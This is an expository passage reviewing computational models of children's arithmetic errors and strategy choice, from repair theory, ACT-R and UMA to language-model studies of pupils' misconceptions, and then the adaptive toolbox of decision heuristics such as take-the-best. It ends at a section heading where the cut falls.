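A pupil could follow one bug consistently on a test and a different one, just as consistently, a few days later. Brown and VanLehn had at first assumed that bugs would be as stable as the rest of a pupil's procedure, as they are in a computer program, and they reacted with "shock and disbelief" when the evidence suggested otherwise. VanLehn adds that bugs often appear and disappear with no teaching in between.

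Repair theory attributes this *bug migration* to the pupil forgetting her repair after the test and making another one next time, while the gap in her procedure stays the same. She might answer 304 − 106 with 208 on Monday and 108 on Thursday. The theory allows this change because both answers come from the same impasse. It does not predict a switch to 298, because that answer comes from a different gap, in which the pupil changes the 0 to 9 but forgets to take one from the 3.

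Some pupils may store their repair in long-term memory, and Brown and VanLehn found pupils who had the same bug months apart. Others may change repairs in the middle of a test. Brown and VanLehn call this *tinkering*, and they found a few examples by studying a small part of the data by hand. DEBUGGY cannot diagnose these pupils because no single bug fits all their answers.

A tinkering pupil uses a strategy mixture, since she makes different repairs on different problems. Her answers could look random to a teacher even if they all come from one missing step. When a pupil seems inconsistent, looking for a missing step may therefore be more useful than looking for a stable bug.

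The evidence for bug migration was anecdotal in 1980. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn reports that his 1982 study confirmed many of repair theory's predictions, including that bugs migrate over short periods. This supports the idea that pupils keep the same gap but change the repair.

However, Brown and VanLehn had partly protected the theory from failed predictions about memory or thinking time, because applying it to either required further assumptions. For example, they expected a pupil to pause when she makes a repair. If researchers found no such pauses, Brown and VanLehn would drop the assumption that repairs take longer than ordinary steps and keep the theory. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it means the clearest tests are still its predictions about which bugs occur and which do not.

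### Where the gaps come from

Deleting rules is a convenient way to describe an incomplete procedure, but Brown and VanLehn stress that they do not think pupils learn the whole procedure and then lose a rule. VanLehn then developed a theory of how pupils acquire such procedures and set it out in his book *Mind Bugs* (1990). In the American schools he describes, pupils learn subtraction in about ten lessons over some three years, so many take a test before they have learned every step.

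VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, argues that pupils learn arithmetic mainly by generalising from worked examples, not by understanding the teacher's explanation, as is commonly thought. This can explain bugs that repair theory misses. For example, some pupils always borrow from the leftmost digit, so they answer 733 − 216 with 427. In a two-digit problem, the leftmost digit is also the next digit to the left, so a pupil who has practised only those problems cannot tell whether the rule is to borrow from the leftmost digit or from the next one.

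In this view, a teacher could prevent some bugs by choosing better examples. Neither a list of bugs nor an account of repairs alone would suggest this.

### Language models as models of pupils

Researchers are now testing whether language models can predict such errors, which could help with tutoring. A model may be good at arithmetic but bad at working out which rule a child is following.

*MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) presents a library of 101 *malrules*, faulty rules that a computer can run, drawn from 67 sources on how pupils learn. It also provides 498 problem templates for these rules. In one test, a language model is given a pupil's answer of 13 for √(x² + 25) at x = 8. It must then predict how far the same pupil will say she is from her starting point after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. If she believes that √(a² + b²) = a + b, she will answer 11, although the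 true distance is about 8.5.

Nine language models solved 66% of ordinary problems but predicted only 40% of the pupil's answers when the new problem came from a different template. Giving the models the pupil's working raised their prediction accuracy by 3 to 15 percentage points.

Some of these failures might come from ambiguous evidence, since a single wrong answer can fit several bugs, as 33 does for 50 − 23. But Chen and colleagues also tested the models by describing the faulty rule to them. Three of the larger models averaged 47.5% when given the description and 49.3% when they had to infer the rule from an example. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to be the main problem for these models, unless the descriptions were also unclear.

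The simulated pupil in these tests is a program that applies the same malrule every time. Chen and colleagues call misconceptions remarkably stable, but VanLehn found that subtraction bugs are often unstable. A model with a perfect score would be good at following faulty rules but might still predict real children's answers badly.

Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, train language models to imitate pupils' errors, using misconceptions described in words. Their method, MISTAKE, needs no examples of human errors. A language model generates wrong answers to each question. One model then infers the misconception behind a wrong answer, and another answers the question as a pupil with that misconception would.

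In one example, 17 is the wrong answer given for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The first model might infer that the pupil thinks the range is the largest number. If the second model produces 17 from that description, the description matches the answer, and the researchers can give the example more weight in training. They train both models on such examples, use the models to generate new ones, and repeat.

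A misconception can fully explain a wrong answer even if no child has ever held it. Ross and Andreas therefore tested their models on 1,857 school mathematics questions for which experienced teachers had written the wrong answers and labelled the misconceptions. Training made the models up to 9% more accurate at simulating pupils and 15% better at identifying misconceptions. The teachers' labels are a better check than the models' agreement with each other, but they are still judgements about why a pupil might choose an answer.

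### Are a language model's own errors systematic?

A language model can imitate a pupil's bug without having bugs of its own. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied a model's own mistakes in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, pairs of three-digit numbers to add, and trained probes on its internal activations at the equals sign, just before it answers. The probes predicted the first digit of the answer.

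In the later layers, probes were about 92% accurate at recovering the digit the model was about to give. Other probes recovered the correct digit with over 90% accuracy, even though the model answered half of the problems wrong. By comparing the two digits, Sun and colleagues could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the model was about to make a mistake, where guessing would give 50%.

A probe might do the addition itself, so Sun and colleagues checked whether probes could compute the answer from the two input numbers. At an early layer, probes could read the digits of these numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy but could not recover the correct answer. Sun and colleagues conclude that the later layers probably contain partial, noisy information about the correct answer, which the model doesn't fully use. The check is not conclusive because they trained the probes on only 560 problems, which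 may be too few for a probe to learn to add even when it has the numbers.

The same probes also detected errors with over 80% accuracy in word problems that the model solved step by step. Having the model redo the steps they flagged corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct ones wrong.

These results show that a probe can detect the model's errors, but they do not show that the errors follow a faulty rule. To show that by the standard used for pupils, a researcher would have to find a procedure that reproduces the model's wrong answers digit by digit and then predicts its answers to new problems. If the errors come from an ensemble of heuristics, there might be no such procedure.

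## Models that produce a repertoire of strategies from a few mechanisms

Repair theory derives a variety of subtraction errors from a small set of repairs. Other psychologists have similarly written programs that try to produce a child's whole mixture of strategies for ordinary arithmetic, and the way it changes with practice, from a few mechanisms. Such a program explains less if its designers put in more of its behaviour by hand.

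### Strong and weak memories

In Siegler and Jeff Shrager's 1984 model, a child links each problem to several possible answers, right and wrong, and each link has a strength. These strengths make up the problem's *distribution of associations*. The distribution is *peaked* if one answer has most of the strength and *flat* if several answers share it.

When the child tries to retrieve an answer, the chance of thinking of a particular answer is the strength of its link to the problem divided by the total strength of all the problem's links. In an example from Siegler, the link between 2 + 1 and 3 has a strength of 0.80 out of a total of 1.00, so the child thinks of 3 on 80% of attempts. For 3 + 5, the strength is spread more evenly across answers. The child states an answer only if its strength exceeds a threshold called the *confidence criterion*. If repeated attempts fail, the child counts.

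Suppose that 3 + 5 has a strength of 0.25 for 8, 0.20 each for 6, 7 and 9, and 0.15 for 5, and that no wrong answer to 2 + 1 has a strength above 0.10. If the child makes only one attempt at retrieval, the results depend on the criterion:

| Confidence criterion | 2 + 1: says 3 | 3 + 5: says 8 | 3 + 5: says a wrong answer | 3 + 5: counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.22 | 80% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
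| 0.18 | 80% | 25% | 60% | 15% |

With a strict criterion, the child usually remembers the answer to 2 + 1 and always counts to solve 3 + 5. These are sensible choices, although the model never compares retrieval with counting. A loose criterion leads to quick wrong answers. Differences in the criterion could explain why some children, whom Siegler called "perfectionists", count even when they could probably remember the answer.

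The distributions come from practice. Each time a child states an answer, the link between that answer and the problem gets stronger, even if the answer is wrong. A child who works out 8 × 4 by repeated addition may add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36. Children often make the same errors later when they retrieve answers from memory, and so do adults under time pressure.

A model can recover from early mistakes. Siegler's simulation of multiplication got 8 × 9 wrong on eight of its first ten attempts, but by the end of learning it was right on 99% of trials. Repeated addition had produced 72 more often than any other single answer, so 72 gradually became the answer most strongly associated with the problem. Using an accurate backup strategy therefore eventually removes the need for it, because it builds the peaked distribution of associations that makes retrieval possible.

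### Choosing by speed and accuracy

The 1984 model always tries retrieval first, so it explains little about why a child would choose one way of counting over another. In Siegler's 1988 simulation, strategies compete. In 1995, he and Shipley developed this idea into ASCM, the Adaptive Strategy Choice Model.

The 1988 program records how fast and accurate each strategy has been, both on the current problem and in general. These records determine each strategy's strength, and the program chooses a strategy with probability equal to its share of the total strength. For a new problem, the program relies on the general record. A new strategy has no record, so the program gives it temporary "novelty points" that give it some chance of being chosen.

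This competition can explain why kindergarteners and first graders use the min strategy much more on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5. The min strategy takes a tenth as many counts as counting from one on 9 + 1, and half as many on 5 + 5. But young children find it harder to count on from an arbitrary number, so each of those counts is slower and more likely to go wrong. Suppose that a count takes 0.5 seconds and fails 2% of the time when the child starts from one, and takes 1.2 seconds and fails 6% of the time when the child starts from a larger number:

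| Problem | Strategy | Counts | Time | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | Counting from one | 10 | 5.0 s | 82% |
| 9 + 1 | Min strategy | 1 | 1.2 s | 94% |
| 5 + 5 | Counting from one | 10 | 5.0 s | 82% |
| 5 + 5 | Min strategy | 5 | 6.0 s | 73% |

With figures like these, the program learns to prefer the min strategy for 9 + 1 and counting from one for 5 + 5, without being given a rule for either problem. Retrieval eventually takes over on 5 + 5 as the link to 10 gets stronger.

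Siegler built three strategies (retrieval, the min strategy and counting from one) into the simulation, along with the extra difficulty of counting on. The simulation therefore explains how children choose among strategies but not how they come to have them. Siegler called this perhaps its most conspicuous gap.

In *Individual Differences in Addition Strategy Choice*, Rhodes, Lukowski and colleagues (2018) tested 376 adolescents and confirmed another assumption of these models, that performance depends on both the problem and the person. Most theories of arithmetic would predict the same, so this is only weak support for Siegler's mechanism.

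### Building new strategies from old ones

SCADS, the Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation, keeps the competition between strategies but starts with only retrieval and the sum strategy that children learn at school. Two rules let it create new strategies. One removes redundant steps, so that the program can stop counting the same fingers twice. The other finds an order of steps that has worked better, such as starting with the larger number, and makes it permanent.

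These rules could also produce nonsense, such as counting the first number twice and ignoring the second. SCADS therefore checks each proposed strategy against a *goal sketch*, which requires any addition strategy to represent both numbers and include both in the answer. If a strategy fails this check, SCADS rejects it without trying it.

Shrager and Siegler (1998) list eight parallels between their program, SCADS, and children's behaviour. For example, the program discovers the same strategies as children in the same order, does so without having failed first, and uses a new strategy more widely after challenging problems. These similarities are strong, but they are not predictions, because Siegler's team built the program to explain data they already had.

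Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014) object in *Two Plus Three Is Five* that SCADS changes strategies far faster than children do, and that it does not explain how a child could know what a good addition strategy requires before mastering addition. Some evidence suggests that children have this knowledge, since those who have not discovered the min strategy still rate it above an incorrect strategy when they see both.

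Hansen and colleagues built a program without a goal sketch. It learns by reinforcement, trying actions and becoming more likely to repeat those that lead to a reward. The actions are small, such as raising one more finger while saying the next number. The program starts with the sum strategy and a weak tendency to keep counting.

That tendency sometimes makes the program keep counting past the first number instead of starting again from one. If it then stops at the right total, it has used the shortcut sum strategy. It can also remember where counting out the first number ends and skip that step. Starting with the larger number brings the reward sooner, so the program arrives at the min strategy. The program made errors on 13.4% of trials, compared with 15% in the study by Siegler and Jenkins, and none of the errors the researchers examined involved counting one number twice.

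The researchers named the program's strategies afterwards by looking at its sequences of actions, because the program does not store strategies as units. On 13% of trials it recalled the larger number and then continued with the sum strategy, a combination that nobody has reported in children. Hansen and colleagues suggest that observers may have recorded it as the ordinary sum strategy. If they are right, some strategies on psychologists' lists are names for common sequences of smaller steps.

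Hansen and colleagues still built the starting strategy and the tendency to keep counting into their model, and they tested only sums up to 5. But these assumptions are easier to justify than a goal sketch, because all the children in the study could already count.

### A lifetime of arithmetic in ACT-R

The mechanisms in SCADS were designed for arithmetic. Christian Lebiere instead used ACT-R, a *cognitive architecture*, or general model of the mind that researchers can apply to many tasks. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes ACT-R as a set of modules and explains how they work together. ACT-R stores facts such as 2 + 3 = 5 as *chunks* and skills as *production rules* of the form "if these conditions hold, do this".

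Each chunk has an activation, which depends on how often and how recently the person has used it, how well it fits the current context, and random noise. The first part is the *base-level activation*:

B = ln(t<sub>1</sub><sup>−d</sup> + t<sub>2</sub><sup>−d</sup> + …)

where t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub> and so on are the times since each use, and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. If the total activation without noise is A, retrieval succeeds with probability

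1/(1 + e<sup>−(A − τ)/s</sup>)

where τ is the retrieval threshold and s is the amount of noise. The time that retrieval takes is proportional to e<sup>−A</sup>.

These equations produce a problem-size effect if people practise small problems more. Davies (1999), summarising Lebiere's 1998 thesis, reports the model's assumption that people meet the smallest additions four times as often as the largest. If encounters with both are spread over time in the same way, the sum inside the logarithm is four times as large for the smallest additions, which raises their activation by ln 4 (about 1.39). Other things being equal, retrieval then takes a quarter of the time. With s = 0.25, if the chunk for the largest addition is exactly at the threshold, retrieval succeeds half the time for that addition and 99.6% of the time for the smallest.

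When several production rules could apply, ACT-R tends to choose the one with the highest *utility*. In later versions, a rule's utility U changes after each reward R:

new U = U + α(R − U)

where α is the learning rate. If U is 5, R is 10 and α is 0.2, U rises to 6 after one reward and 6.8 after the next. The version that Lebiere used instead calculated utility as PG − C, where P is the probability of success, G is the value of the goal and C is the cost. As Whitehill (2013), in *Understanding ACT-R*, complains, the official theory is spread over many articles and books.

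Lebiere's program first searches its memory for an answer and calculates one if that fails. It stores the result as a chunk, or strengthens the chunk if it already exists, so it gradually shifts from calculation to retrieval, as in Logan's instance theory. *Explaining Mistakes in Single Digit Multiplication* (Buwalda, Borst and colleagues, 2016) describes the program's three sources of error. It can make a mistake in the calculation, retrieve a stored mistake, or retrieve a similar fact, such as 3 × 4 = 12 for 3 × 5. Lebiere, Anderson and Reder had already used this kind of imperfect matching, along with noise and a limit on retrieval, to simulate errors in algebra.

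Earlier simulations often needed new assumptions about what people know at each age, which gave their designers many chances to adjust them. Lebiere therefore simulated 20 years of practice with one set of parameters and about 4,000 problems a year. This is a much harder test, and Davies reports several places where the basic model failed it:

- It predicted too few errors on near-ties such as 6 + 7, because confusing 6 + 7 with 7 + 6 does no harm.
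- It often answered 1 + 8 with 8, because the 8 in the problem activated the fact 1 + 7 = 8. Lebiere changed how the program strengthens links between chunks to prevent this.
- It needed a special way of representing ties such as 6 + 6.

Buwalda and colleagues tested a related model against about 8.5 million attempts at multiplication by Dutch schoolchildren, using standard parameter settings rather than fitting them to the data. The children's most common wrong answer to 1 × 2 was 1, which retrieval and repeated addition could not explain, so they had to add a faulty version of the rule for multiplying by 1. Utility learning then led the model to use the correct version more often than the faulty one.

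The model also answered 3 × 4 with 15 too often because it measures the similarity of two numbers by their ratio. This assumption can help with one kind of error, but it makes 4 closer to 5 than to 3, so the model confuses 3 × 4 with 3 × 5.

### Fractions and the textbook

FARRA (Fraction Arithmetic Reflects Rules and Associations), a 2017 model by Braithwaite, Pyke and Siegler, explains errors in fraction arithmetic. Braithwaite and Siegler extend it to whole numbers and decimals in *A Unified Model of Arithmetic with Whole Numbers, Fractions, and Decimals*. Their model, UMA, uses production rules but is not an ACT-R model.

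UMA contains both correct rules and faulty ones, called mal-rules. Each mal-rule is a correct rule with part of it deleted. Deleting a condition causes *overgeneralisation*, in which a pupil uses a procedure on the wrong kind of problem. For example, a pupil who adds fractions by working separately on the numerators and denominators, as in multiplication, gets 3/5 + 1/4 = 4/9. Deleting part of the action causes *omission*, in which a pupil skips a step. On the same problem, a pupil who changes the denominators to 20 but leaves the numerators alone gets 3/20 + 1/20 = 4/20.

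Each feature of a problem, such as "addition" or "equal denominators", has a weight linking it to each rule. A rule's activation A is the average of these weights for the problem's features, and the probability that UMA chooses it is e<sup>gA</sup> divided by the sum of the same expression over all available rules. The parameter g controls how much past experience affects the choice. If a correct rule's activation is 20 points higher than a mal-rule's, a simulated pupil with g = 0.10 picks the correct rule 88% of the time, while one with g = 0.01 picks it only 55% of the time.

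A correct answer adds 1 to the weights of the rules that produced it. A wrong answer changes them by 0.5 − d, where d is the *error discount* (a different d from the one in ACT-R). A pupil with d = 0.9 weakens a rule by 0.4 after a mistake, but one with d = 0.1 strengthens it by 0.4. The second pupil can therefore keep using whichever strategy she learned first, even though it often fails.

Braithwaite and Siegler created 1,000 simulated pupils with different parameters and trained them on 3,222 problems from a textbook series for grades 1 to 6, in the order of the books. They then compared the pupils with real children on 16 fraction problems and 12 decimal problems:

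| | Fractions | Decimals |
|---|---|---|
| Children's accuracy | 51.6% | 64.3% |
| UMA's accuracy | 52.6% | 73.8% |
| Problems on which UMA produced the children's commonest wrong answer | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| Children's errors that UMA also produced | 72.2% | 60.9% |
| UMA's errors that children also made | 77.5% | 82.2% |
| Correlation between error frequencies | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The mix of problems in textbooks helps to explain why children find 3/5 × 1/5 harder than 3/5 × 1/4, although both need the same procedure. Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler (2021), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Rational Number Arithmetic*, report that multiplications with equal denominators made up only 1% of the fraction problems in textbooks, while those with unequal denominators made up 29%. Children got 37% of the equal-denominator multiplications right and 58% of the unequal-denominator ones. UMA shows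 the same pattern, with 54.7% and 66.0%, because it learns to link equal denominators with addition and subtraction more than with multiplication.

Both children and UMA do better at adding and subtracting fractions with equal denominators, although the training set contained more problems with unequal ones. Practice therefore does not explain this difference. Braithwaite and Siegler attribute it to intrinsic difficulty, since unequal denominators require an extra step that can go wrong. This is reasonable, but practice and difficulty can have opposite effects, so a model that includes both can fit many patterns after the fact. UMA is less flexible because its rules and training problems fix the strength of each effect.

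UMA's five most common wrong answers to 6 × 9 were 45, 36, 72, 63 and 48. In the Dutch data they were 45, 56, 63, 36 and 53. UMA's five don't include 56 or 53, perhaps because it makes most of its multiplication errors by adding too many or too few times.

### How much the designers put in

A model can explain a repertoire without listing it only if its designers supplied much less than it produces. The models differ a good deal in this respect:

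| Model | What the designers supplied | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Siegler's 1988 simulation | Three addition strategies | Which strategy a child uses on each problem, and how this changes |
| SCADS | Retrieval, the sum strategy, rules for changing strategies and a goal sketch | New strategies and the order of their discovery |
| Lebiere's model | About ten production rules for addition | Times, errors and the shift to retrieval over 20 years |
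| UMA | Correct rules and mal-rules | Particular wrong answers, their frequencies and differences between pupils |

Only SCADS and the program by Hansen and colleagues produce new strategies. The other models start with a list of strategies and explain how people use them. UMA's list is short, and just four mal-rules for decimals were enough to produce the children's most common error on all 12 problems. But Braithwaite and Siegler chose by hand which parts of which rules to delete, a step they hope to automate. A program that made every possible deletion might produce many errors that no child makes, as the extended version of repair theory did.

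Designers can also build the answer into a model through its free parameters. UMA has six, four of which vary between simulated pupils. Braithwaite and Siegler chose values that gave reasonable results in early tests, rather than basing them on theory or earlier research. However, they used the same values for all three kinds of number, which left less room to fit each set of data separately. Too many simulated pupils switched between strategies, a mismatch that fitting the fraction data alone would probably have reduced.

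Critics also say ACT-R has too many parameters. According to Davies's summary, Lebiere replies that researchers have almost settled on one value for decay and have narrowed the range for noise. In *The dynamics of cognition*, Lebiere (1999) adds that the values that fit human behavior best also make the simulation perform best. That is a good reason to think the values were not chosen just for convenience, though the designer still decides what counts as good performance.

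Successful predictions are better evidence for a model than a good fit to existing data. Before collecting new data from 92 children, Braithwaite and colleagues used FARRA to predict how children would do decimal arithmetic. They expected most errors to come from using strategies that suit another operation or kind of number. As predicted, 72% of addition errors involved a multiplication strategy, and 69% of multiplication errors involved an addition strategy. Earlier studies had found such errors but had not measured how common they were.

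They also predicted that each child would mostly use correct strategies, rely on an addition strategy, rely on a multiplication strategy, or switch between the two. These groups covered 97% of the children, but their definitions leave little room for anything else. A child who used only these two strategies would fit one of the groups unless they mostly used the wrong strategy for both addition and multiplication. The prediction about errors was riskier, because the children could have made most of their mistakes by carrying out the right strategy incorrectly.

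## The adaptive toolbox of decision heuristics

A child who can't remember 3 + 6 can find the answer by counting, but many everyday judgements have no such algorithm. Someone who doesn't know the populations of Essen and Bremen, for example, can only guess which city is larger by using *cues*, facts that tend to go with a large population, such as having a soccer team in the top league. In the 1990s, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues proposed that people make many such guesses with a collection of simple heuristics, called the *adaptive toolbox*.

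Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, build these heuristics from three kinds of part. A *search rule* sets the order in which a person looks for cues or options, a *stopping rule* sets when the search ends, and a *decision rule* turns the findings into a choice. Changing one part gives a new heuristic:

| Heuristic | Search rule | Stopping rule | Decision rule |
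|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Most reliable cue first | Stop at the first cue on which the options differ | Choose the option that this cue favours |
| Take-the-last | Cue that settled the last choice first | The same | The same |
| Minimalist | Cues in random order | The same | The same |
| Satisficing | Options as they turn up | Stop at the first option that is good enough | Choose it |

Satisficing is older than the adaptive toolbox. As Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recount in *Homo Heuristicus*, Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that someone looking for a house, for example, decides what would be acceptable and takes the first house that meets that standard. The parts of a heuristic can't be combined freely, because someone who stops at the first cue that separates two options has only that cue to decide by.

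A heuristic is *ecologically rational* to the degree that it fits the structure of the environment in which a person uses it. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) report an example they found by accident. They tested several methods on pairs of German cities, at first in a fixed order that paired the largest city with each of the others, then the second largest, and so on. Take-the-last beat the other methods by about ten percentage points because a cue that had just favoured the larger city would often favour it again. When they shuffled the pairs, take-the-last did slightly worse than take-the-best.

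### Take-the-best on two cities

Gigerenzer and Goldstein used the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and nine yes/no cues. A cue's *validity* is the proportion of cases in which it is right when it separates two cities:

v = R/(R + W)

This counts only the pairs in which one city has the feature and the other does not. R is the number of these pairs in which the city with the feature is larger, and W is the number in which it is smaller. The soccer cue has a validity of 0.87. Four of the cues look like this for three cities:

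| Cue | Validity | Essen | Bremen | Leipzig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no | no |
| Has been an exposition site | 0.91 | yes | no | yes |
| Top-league soccer team | 0.87 | no | yes | no |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes | no |
| Weighted sum | | 0.91 | 1.64 | 0.91 |
| Population | | 626,973 | 551,219 | 511,079 |

A person who uses take-the-best to compare Essen with Bremen goes through the cues from the top:

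1. Neither city is the national capital, so the person moves on to the next cue.
2. Essen has been an exposition site and Bremen has not, so the search stops.
3. The person chooses Essen, which is correct.

Someone who instead uses a weighted sum adds up the validities of each city's features. Bremen gets 1.64 and Essen 0.91, so this person wrongly chooses Bremen. For Leipzig and Bremen, the cues are the same, but the weighted sum gives the right answer and take-the-best the wrong one. With all nine cues, the sums are 3.71 for Essen, 3.13 for Bremen and 3.66 for Leipzig, and the two methods agree on both pairs.

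Take-the-best is *noncompensatory*, meaning that no combination of lower-ranked cues can overturn the deciding cue. In the weighted sum, soccer and the state capital together outweigh the exposition site. But if the four weights were 8, 4, 2 and 1, each would exceed the sum of those below it, and the weighted sum would always match take-the-best's choice. Todd and Gigerenzer therefore expect take-the-best to do well where the importance of cues falls off steeply. They also expect it to do well where there are few cues for many objects.

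A weighted sum is a small ensemble of heuristics because every cue contributes to the total, whereas take-the-best is not an ensemble because a single cue determines each choice. The two can produce identical choices when the weights fall steeply from one cue to the next, so a researcher may need to observe which cues people look up, and in what order, to tell them apart.

### Twenty data sets

In the test on German cities, Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who knew different amounts about them. On average, take-the-best gave the right answer for 65.8% of pairs. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that finds the best-fitting weights and allows for overlap between cues, got 65.7% right.

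The German cities might have been a lucky choice, so in 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein repeated the competition on 20 real data sets. Their subjects included school dropout rates and the fertility of fish, according to Collins, in *Model complexity*. They first tested each method on the same data from which it had learned its weights or cue order (fitting), and then on data it had not used (prediction). Todd and Gigerenzer report the averages:

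| Method | Cues used, out of 7.7 | Right when fitting | Right when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Dawes's rule | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Dawes's rule counts the cues for and against each option without weighting them. Regression fitted the known data best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new data, compared with four for each of the other methods.

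Take-the-best predicted only two percentage points better than Dawes's rule and three better than regression. Todd and Gigerenzer also say that the simple heuristics did nearly as well as much more complex Bayesian methods. The competition is better evidence that people can ignore most cues with little loss of accuracy than that take-the-best is the most accurate method.

### Why ignoring information can improve prediction

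A method's expected squared error on new cases has three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is the difference between the truth and the method's average estimate over many possible samples. *Variance* measures how much the estimates change from one sample to another. *Noise* is variation that no method can predict.

Suppose that the true weight of a cue is 0.6. One person always uses 0.5, which gives a bias of 0.1 and no variance. Another estimates the weight from n past cases, with no bias but a variance of 1/n. Their expected squared errors about the weight are:

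| Past cases | Weight fixed at 0.5 | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

With fewer than 100 cases, the person who ignores the data does better. Collins explains that equal weights succeed because, although biased, they are less affected by random variation in the data than regression is. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) give the example of a business that treats a customer as lost after nine months without a purchase. This rule probably has a high bias, but it requires estimating only one number.

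A person who uses take-the-best still has to learn the order of the cues from experience, but they can judge each cue separately. Regression also has to account for how the cues overlap, which means 36 pairs for nine cues. Ignoring the overlap adds bias but reduces variance, because the person has fewer opportunities to mistake chance patterns for real ones. More data shrinks the variance but not the bias, so a method that uses more information should eventually catch up unless the heuristic fits the environment very closely.

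### How well people's choices fit

The *recognition heuristic* is to choose the option you recognise when you recognise only one of the two. In a pilot study by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, when Chicago students recognised only one of two German cities, it was the larger one about 80% of the time. A student who recognises half the cities and knows nothing else about them can use the heuristic on about half of all pairs and has to guess on the rest, which gives 65% right answers. If the student then learns the names of all the other cities, the heuristic never applies and accuracy drops to 50%.

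Todd and Gigerenzer report that when people recognised only one of two cities, they chose it as the larger in about 90% of cases. They still did so in 92% of cases after learning facts suggesting that some of the recognised cities were small. If people had been estimating the size of the recognised city from what they knew about it, these facts should have changed more of their choices.

*Towards Competitive Instead of Biased Testing of Heuristics* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2011) discusses a dispute over a later experiment by Richter and Späth. German participants learned whether American cities they recognised had an international airport. They chose the recognised city 98% of the time when it had an airport and 82% of the time when it did not. Richter and Späth concluded that people weigh recognition against other cues.

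But people differed widely around the average of 82%. Even with a cue against the recognised city, 17 of the 28 participants chose it on at least 31 of 32 trials, while the others seemed to guess or do something else. Hilbig and Richter replied that only about three in ten participants used the heuristic consistently, by a criterion of 96%. Brighton and Gigerenzer objected that no model of judgement meets that standard. Prospect theory, a leading theory of risky choice, typically predicts 75% to 80% of choices between two options.

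They argue that researchers should instead compare rival models on the same data. When Marewski and colleagues did this in 2010, none of five models that combined recognition with other information predicted choices better than the recognition heuristic. This is good evidence that the heuristic is a useful approximation, although the drop from 98% to 82% suggests that some people did take the airport into account.

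The evidence for take-the-best is weaker. Todd and Gigerenzer found signs of it when people had to look up cues, especially under time pressure, but many participants seemed to use more complex strategies or did not fit any category. In an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, 38% of participants paid for an objectively useless cue, which violates take-the-best's stopping rule.

### The work of ranking the cues

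Juslin and Persson object that take-the-best is simple only after someone has ranked the cues, which is difficult. The 83 German cities form 3,403 pairs, so fully calculating the validities of nine cues would mean checking each cue on every pair, a total of 30,627 checks.

One reply is that people need only a rough, subjective order of the cues. They might also learn heuristics from other people, as Todd and Gigerenzer suggest. Using a weighted sum requires the validities too, so the objection is not specific to take-the-best.

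But Dawes's rule requires knowing only which way each cue points, and it predicted almost as well. The minimalist heuristic requires equally little knowledge and was six points less accurate than take-the-best. The order of the cues therefore accounts for much of take-the-best's success, and a full theory has to explain how people learn that order.

### Can anyone refute a toolbox?

Brighton and Gigerenzer point out that a person who does not follow the recognition heuristic may still be using another one, such as choosing by the airport alone. This is a fair point about any single experiment, but if researchers can add a new heuristic for every result that doesn't fit, no result can count against the toolbox. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, call this problem "strategy sprawl".

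Their solution is to compare models by a *Bayes factor*, the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another. The probability of data D under a model M is an average over all the values that its parameters θ could have:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

where p(θ | M) is how probable each value was before anyone saw the data. A flexible model allows for many different results, so it has to give each of them a lower probability.

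Suppose that strategies A, B and C give different answers to each of 40 problems, and a person gives A's answer every time. If the person never makes slips, a model with only A gives these data a probability of 1. A toolbox that contains A and B has to allow for every possible share β of problems on which the person uses A. If all shares are equally probable beforehand, the probability of the data is

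∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> β<sup>40</sup> dβ = 1/41

and the Bayes factor is 41 in favour of A alone. Adding C to the toolbox, with all mixtures equally probable, lowers the probability to 1/861. An unnecessary tool therefore counts heavily against a model, even though the larger toolbox can still reproduce every answer.

Scheibehenne and colleagues simulated 80 choices between two options with models that allowed for slips. When the simulated person always used one strategy, the Bayes factor was 40 in favour of that strategy alone. When the person used a second strategy for a fifth of the choices, the Bayes factor was 19 in favour of the toolbox model.

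They then reanalysed an experiment in which Rieskamp and Otto gave feedback that rewarded take-the-best to 20 people and feedback that rewarded a weighted sum to another 20. For 16 people in the first group, a toolbox with both strategies explained the last 48 choices better than take-the-best alone. For 14 people in the second group, the weighted sum alone did better than the toolbox, so the test can reject a toolbox. The first group's results also suggest that most of them did not use take-the-best throughout, even though the feedback favoured it.

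A Bayes factor only compares models, so the favored model may still describe the data badly. Researchers must also specify the tools in advance, and rejecting one pair of tools leaves every other pair possible. The test can therefore refute a particular toolbox, but the general claim that people have one remains very hard to refute. The test also estimates how often a person uses each tool but does not explain how the person selects it.

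### Shared parts and the environment

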